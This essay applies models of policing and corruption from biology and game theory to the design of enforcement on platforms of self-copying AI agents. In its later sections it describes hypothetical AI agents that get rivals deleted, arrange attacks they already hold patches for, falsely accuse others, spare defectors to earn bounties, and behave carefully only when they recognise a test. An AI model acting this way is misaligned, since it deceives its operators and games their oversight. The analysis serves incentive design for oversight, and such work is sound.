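Some insects seem to profit from policing others. Binghamton University gives the example of worker bees that lay a few eggs themselves but stop other workers from laying. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) reports that policing in the social wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* seems to be largely confined to the queen and the workers that lay. A laying worker that removes a rival's egg leaves more of the colony's food and space for her own sons. But insects that don't lay can also police. When researchers put *Diacamma*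 ants with developed ovaries into established colonies, ants with inactive ovaries attacked them.

### Lighter penalties for the police

Police may also face lighter penalties than everyone else. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán studied this in 2011 in a model they called the corruption game, and Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin extended it a year later. Agents meet in random pairs. Each cooperates or defects, and either punishes defectors or doesn't, so there are four types. In the 2012 simulations, two cooperators got 2 each, a defector that exploited a cooperator got 4 while its victim lost 1, and two defectors got nothing. Punishing took 0.2 from the punisher. An ordinary defector lost $p$ when punished, and a corrupt police officer (a defector that also punishes) lost $q$.

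Corrupt police can last only if $p$ is greater than $q + 0.2$. Otherwise ordinary defectors do better and displace them. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán therefore concluded that penalties for police should always be lower than penalties for others, because corrupt police kept everyone else cooperating.

The payoffs show how good a bargain this is. When $q$ is above about 0.8, the population settles into a mixture of corrupt police and cooperators who don't punish. The two types must then do equally well, which makes the share of corrupt police $2.01/(q+1.2)$:

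| Penalty for corrupt police ($q$) | Corrupt police | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 26% | −0.24 |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 1.02 |
| 8 | 22% | 78% | 1.34 |

The average payoff would be 0 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated. Corrupt police can sustain a lot of cooperation, but only if they also face substantial penalties. When $q$ is 1.5, everyone would be better off without police, even though a quarter of the population still cooperates.

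The 2012 version added a payment of 0.01 from cooperators who don't punish to every punisher they meet. This makes honest policing stable as long as the penalties for both kinds of defector are above 2, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator. Punishers receive the payment whether or not they catch anyone, like a wage. Without it, honest police would do no better than cooperators who leave punishment to others, even if nobody defected.

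The wage alone can't make a corrupt population honest. Compared with ordinary cooperators, honest police gain 0.01 per meeting but lose 0.2 each time they meet a defector, so they do worse than cooperators whenever more than 5% of agents are corrupt. Simulations that began with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing all ended in universal defection or corruption. Of those that began with nearly all police corrupt, up to 80% ended with honest police. That share was highest when $p$ and $q$ were equal, in which case the other runs ended with everyone defecting.

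Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin point out that small changes to the penalties leave a corrupt population corrupt. If ordinary defectors lose 10, raising the penalty for corrupt police from 3 to 8 cuts the corrupt police's share from 48% to 22%, but corrupt police disappear only when their penalty exceeds 9.8. An operator who gradually raised the penalties for corrupt enforcers would therefore see steady improvement for a long time without getting honest enforcers.

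The model idealizes police by assuming that they never miss a defector or punish the wrong agent. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* models powerful individuals who punish others more easily and escape punishment themselves. It similarly found that punishment could maintain high levels of altruism, but that some ways of punishing were less virtuous than others.

### Umpires who take bribes

Police can also sell their decisions. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models two populations, players and umpires, whose members imitate whoever does best. Players meet in pairs, and each pays the umpire a fee of 0.2. Each can then give up 0.5 to provide the other with 1. An honest umpire fines a defector 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead. Umpires don't keep the fines, so they gain nothing by convicting innocent players.

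For 0.1, a player can find out whether the umpire is honest, and leave before paying the fee if the answer is unwelcome. Whether players use this option drives a cycle:

1. When all umpires are honest, checking them is a waste of money, so players stop.
2. Corrupt umpires now get as much work as honest ones, plus a bribe from the occasional defector. They spread.
3. Defection then pays, and cooperation collapses.
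4. Cooperators who check their umpires become common, and refuse to play under corrupt ones.
5. Honest umpires get more work and take over again.

With these figures, the players under corrupt umpires end up as 75% cooperators who check and 25% defectors who don't. A corrupt umpire gets work only when both players are defectors, which happens in one game in 16, and then collects 0.8 in fees and bribes, for an average of 0.05 per game. An honest umpire would collect 0.4 in every game, eight times as much.

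Umpires in the model are honest most of the time, especially when there are many of them. If new strategies are rare and appear equally often among players and umpires, a group of $N$ umpires has a long-run average of $(19N+87)/109$ honest members for every corrupt one. This is about 2.5 with ten umpires and 18 with 100. The size of the fine or bribe makes no difference within the limits the model assumes. When new strategies appear more often, the cycles can fade into a constant level of corruption.

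Lee and colleagues recommend transparency, but making the information free changes the results very little, probably because players who never look at it do just as well as the others while all umpires are honest. A platform could avoid this problem by automatically checking the enforcer before every transaction, so that the checks don't depend on agents having recently benefited from them.

### Poison-and-antidote genes

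Some drivers kill every offspring that doesn't carry them, which is like enforcement aimed entirely at rivals. Presgraves and colleagues describe one example, the *Spok* genes of the fungus *Podospora*. When a strain with one of these genes mates with a strain without it, the gene makes a poison that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that inherited the gene. The others die, leaving two spores in each sac instead of four. The *wtf* killer genes of fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, work the same way.

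Killing rivals doesn't by itself produce more copies, because the two surviving spores would have survived anyway. In the invasion condition for drivers, $2k(1-t) > 1$, the gene has $k=1$ because it reaches all surviving offspring and $t=0.5$ because it destroys half of all offspring. The left side is then exactly 1, so a rare killer gene becomes neither more nor less common.

It gains once it is common enough for the deaths to make a difference to the whole population. If the killer makes up a share $p$ of all copies of the gene and strains mate at random, a fraction $p(1-p)$ of spores die. Each generation, the killer's share is then multiplied by

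$$\frac{1}{1-p(1-p)}$$

This is 1.01 when the killer's share is 1%, 1.10 at 10% and 1.33 at 50%. A rare killer can spread faster if its surviving carriers get the food or space that their dead siblings would have used.

An AI agent that gets a rival deleted gains only if its own lineage fills the vacancy. Suppose a full server has room for 100 agents, and the operator fills each vacancy by copying a random survivor. A lineage with 20 agents gets about one in five of the vacancies it creates, but a lone agent gets about one in 100. Agents therefore gain most from attacking rivals when they belong to large lineages and when the market is small and closed. An operator could remove much of the incentive by filling vacancies with agents from elsewhere.

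Several killer genes can coexist. According to Presgraves and colleagues, strains of *Podospora anserina* carry different combinations of three *Spok* genes, and strains with different combinations always kill some of each other's spores. One of them, *Spok2*, probably once spread to every strain, but about 13% have since lost it. Once every strain carries a killer gene, there are no spores left for it to kill, so it gives its carriers no advantage.

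*Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* cites modeling work by Rand and Nowak, who considered the full set of punishment strategies and concluded that punishment is mostly a self-interested way to protect oneself against potential competitors.

### Antidotes without the poison

A relative of a killer gene can become a suppressor if it makes the antidote but no poison. In laboratory fission yeast, a gene called *wtf18-2* protects spores from the poison of a related killer gene, *wtf13*. Only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2* are protected.

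Suppose a yeast cell has one copy of the driver and one copy of the antidote-only gene, and passes them on independently. A quarter of its spores inherit both genes, a quarter only the driver, a quarter only the antidote-only gene, and a quarter neither. Only the spores with neither gene die, so deaths fall from a half to a quarter. The antidote-only gene ends up in two thirds of the survivors, more than the half expected under ordinary inheritance. The driver also ends up in two thirds of the survivors, down from all of them.

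This avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because spores without the suppressor get no protection from it. Other suppressors also protect cells that don't inherit them. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a driver called *Dox* disables sperm that carry a Y chromosome. A gene called *Nmy*, which began as a copy of *Dox*, now silences it, so sperm with a Y survive whether or not they inherit *Nmy*.

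An antidote-only gene has an advantage only while poison is present. When the gene is rare, its share grows by the same factor as the killer's, $1/(1-p(1-p))$, which falls to 1 if the killer disappears or takes over completely. Unlike a gene, an AI agent might be able to keep up the supply of poison.

Suppose attackers keep crashing new instances on a platform, and one agent writes a patch that prevents this. If it gives the patch only to its own copies, its lineage grows relative to the others for as long as the attacks continue, so helping to catch the attackers would end its advantage. An operator could buy the patch and install it for everyone, but it should pay with something that can't be exchanged for copies. Otherwise, agents will gain by arranging attacks for which they already have a patch.

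### An illustration of police paid per conviction

Bounties combine several of these problems. The following figures are invented for illustration. Honest producers leave 1.0 copies per round. Defectors leave 1.2, or none if an enforcer convicts them. An enforcer does no other work. Each round, it inspects five random agents, recognises every defector among them, and receives 0.4 of a copy for each conviction. If it convicts nobody, its running costs leave it with only 0.8 copies. When a share $d$ of agents are defectors, an enforcer therefore leaves

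$$0.8 + 5 \times 0.4\,d = 0.8 + 2d$$

copies. (This ignores cases where two enforcers inspect the same agent, which are uncommon while enforcers are few.) Enforcers outgrow producers when more than 10% of agents are defectors, and shrink relative to producers when fewer are. At 30% defectors, they leave 1.4 copies per round and double relative to producers in about two rounds.

Enforcers reduce the number of defectors only if there are enough enforcers. If they make up a share $e$ of the population, they inspect a share of about $5e$ each round, so a defector leaves $1.2(1-5e)$ copies on average. This is less than 1 when more than 3.3% of agents are enforcers.

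The two populations then cycle like predators and prey. When defectors are common, bounties support a growing number of enforcers, who drive the defectors below 10%. The enforcers then run short of income and dwindle, and the defectors recover, so bounties never eliminate them. With these figures, the swings get wider over time, and a small platform could lose its last enforcers while defectors are scarce.

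Doubling the bounty to 0.8 lowers the share of defectors at which enforcers break even to 5%, but it also makes false accusations more profitable. If there are no defectors, an honest enforcer leaves 0.8 copies, while one that convicts one innocent agent per round leaves 1.2, even at the original bounty of 0.4. Selection for false accusers is therefore especially dangerous just after honest enforcement succeeds, because honest enforcers are then dying out. Convictions may not fall, so the operator could conclude that the platform still has many defectors.

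Reviews can prevent this if they catch enough false convictions. Suppose a reviewer overturns a fraction $v$ of them, and an enforcer loses the bounty and one further copy each time. At a bounty of $B$ copies, making a false accusation pays if

$$B(1-v) > v$$

Reviewers have to overturn at least 29% of false convictions to make them unprofitable when the bounty is 0.4, and at least 44% when it is 0.8. Reviewers who earned a bounty for every conviction they overturned would profit from clearing the guilty.

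An enforcer can also let a defector go and convict its descendants later. Suppose sparing one defector now leads to $G$ convictions later, and the enforcer's own lineage makes a fraction $a$ of them. If enforcers are neither growing nor shrinking, so that a bounty is worth the same whenever it arrives, sparing defectors pays when

$$aG > 1$$

A lineage that polices a platform alone makes all the convictions, so its share $a$ is 1. If it waits five rounds, one defector becomes about 2.5, and it collects 2.5 bounties instead of one. If it shared the later convictions equally with nine other lineages, it would collect only a quarter of a bounty. It would probably get even less, since its rivals would catch many of the defectors before they multiplied.

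Competition between enforcers therefore discourages them from keeping defectors around to profit from punishing them. It doesn't deter false accusations and may encourage them, because an enforcer that accuses more agents multiplies faster.

A sole enforcer could start defectors itself and then convict them for the bounty. This is profitable only if the bounty exceeds the price of a new instance, so an operator who charges $50 for an instance should keep bounties well below $50. That limit doesn't stop an enforcer from sparing existing defectors so that they multiply and it can collect more bounties, because the defectors' victims pay for the new copies.

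### Wages and caps

A fixed wage removes the reward for convicting anyone, but it doesn't keep the number of enforcers in line with the number of defectors. In the illustration, suppose the wage is high enough that each enforcer leaves 1.1 copies per round after covering its running costs. Enforcers then outgrow honest producers even if nobody defects. At 0.9 copies, they die out no matter how many defectors there are.

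*Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (Vilela Mendes, 2025) shows how enforcers who profit from enforcement can destroy a group. In the model, cooperators work and punish shirkers, shirkers choose how much to work, and "authorities" only punish shirkers. Everyone takes a share of the group's output, and that share determines how fast each type grows. When the authorities succeed, they have almost nobody left to punish, so enforcement uses up almost none of their share, while producers still have to work.

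In the model, each producer makes 2 units of goods and uses effort worth 1 unit. If 20% of the group are authorities, nobody shirks and all shares are equal, then everyone receives 1.6 units. Authorities keep all 1.6, but producers have only 0.6 left after subtracting their effort. The authorities therefore grow 2.7 times as fast as the producers they protect. If authorities reached half the group, everyone would receive 1 unit, and producers would have nothing left after subtracting their effort.

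When Vilela Mendes limited authorities to 20% of the population, the group stabilised at a high average fitness. Without the limit, the authorities kept multiplying until the group collapsed. The group also collapsed when their number was limited but their share of the goods grew with their success. Limiting the number of enforcers therefore works only if their share of the goods is limited too.

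The payment rules compare as follows in the invented example:

| How enforcers are paid | Copies left with no defectors | With 10% defectors | With 30% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of a copy per conviction | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fixed wage | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fixed wage, once enforcers reach a 5% cap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No copying by enforcers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the cap assume a constant total population and an operator that removes surplus enforcers at random. With 5% enforcers, about a quarter of all agents face an inspection each round, so defectors leave an average of 0.9 copies each and decline in number. Unlike the bounty hunters, the enforcers stay in place afterwards, taking up at most 5% of the platform's places. A cap below 3.3% would be too low to make defectors decline.

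How the operator chooses which enforcers to keep matters as much as the cap. Keeping those with the most convictions would reward convictions again, as the bounty did. Random removal avoids this, but under a fixed wage, an enforcer that approves everything without looking saves the resources it would have used on inspection and makes more copies of itself than one that inspects properly.

An operator can deal with lazy enforcers by mixing test cases with known answers into their caseload. If half of these are honest work and half are fraud, an enforcer that convicts everyone scores no better than one that convicts nobody. The operator can then reward enforcers for their scores rather than their number of convictions. The test cases have to look like ordinary ones, because otherwise selection will favour enforcers that are careful only when they recognise a test. They also can't cover every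 subtle deviation, since the operator has to know the right answer in advance.

Paying enforcers a share of what the agents they inspect earn would be a mistake. In one laboratory experiment, *Self-serving reward and punishment*, a third player could reward or punish a first player for their behaviour. When the two players' earnings were aligned, so that punishing the first player also reduced the third player's earnings, nearly half of the third players who saw antisocial behaviour avoided punishing it. Only 11 people were in this position, so the exact proportion means little. But an auditor who depends on a client's earnings has the same incentive not to punish.

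### Enforcers that cannot copy themselves

The simplest solution is to stop enforcers from reproducing. The operator starts every enforcer from the same original files, decides how many there should be, and pays for their computing directly. An enforcer that makes false accusations then gets no extra copies, so copying can't spread the habit. The operator has to keep using the original files, because starting new enforcers from the old one with the best record would be selective breeding, with all the problems of judging that record.

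An enforcer that is banned from copying itself can still be biased if it has relatives among the agents it inspects. Most honeybee workers never lay eggs, but selection still acts on how they treat eggs, because they share genes with the bees that hatch. Similarly, if an enforcer's prompt makes it favour agents with the same prompt, and its decisions help those agents multiply, the prompt spreads even though the enforcer leaves no copies itself. An operator who recruits enforcers from the best-performing producers could easily create this situation. Building enforcers from separate files would be safer, as would occasionally giving two of them the same case without telling them which lineage did the work.

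The ban also reduces the value of bribes, but only if enforcers can't pass money on. An enforcer with a wallet could pay for a relative's new instance, or clear an agent that promises to pay for one. An enforcer with neither a wallet nor relatives on the platform can't turn a bribe into copies.

Imitation is harder to prevent. In the model by Lee and colleagues, corrupt umpires spread because other umpires copied successful strategies. Enforcers that can read their colleagues' decisions could likewise pick up their habits, even if none of them has descendants. Enforcers that start afresh for each case, with no access to earlier verdicts, would have less opportunity to imitate each other, but they would also lose what their colleagues had learned about new kinds of fraud unless the operator reviewed those lessons and added them to the original files.
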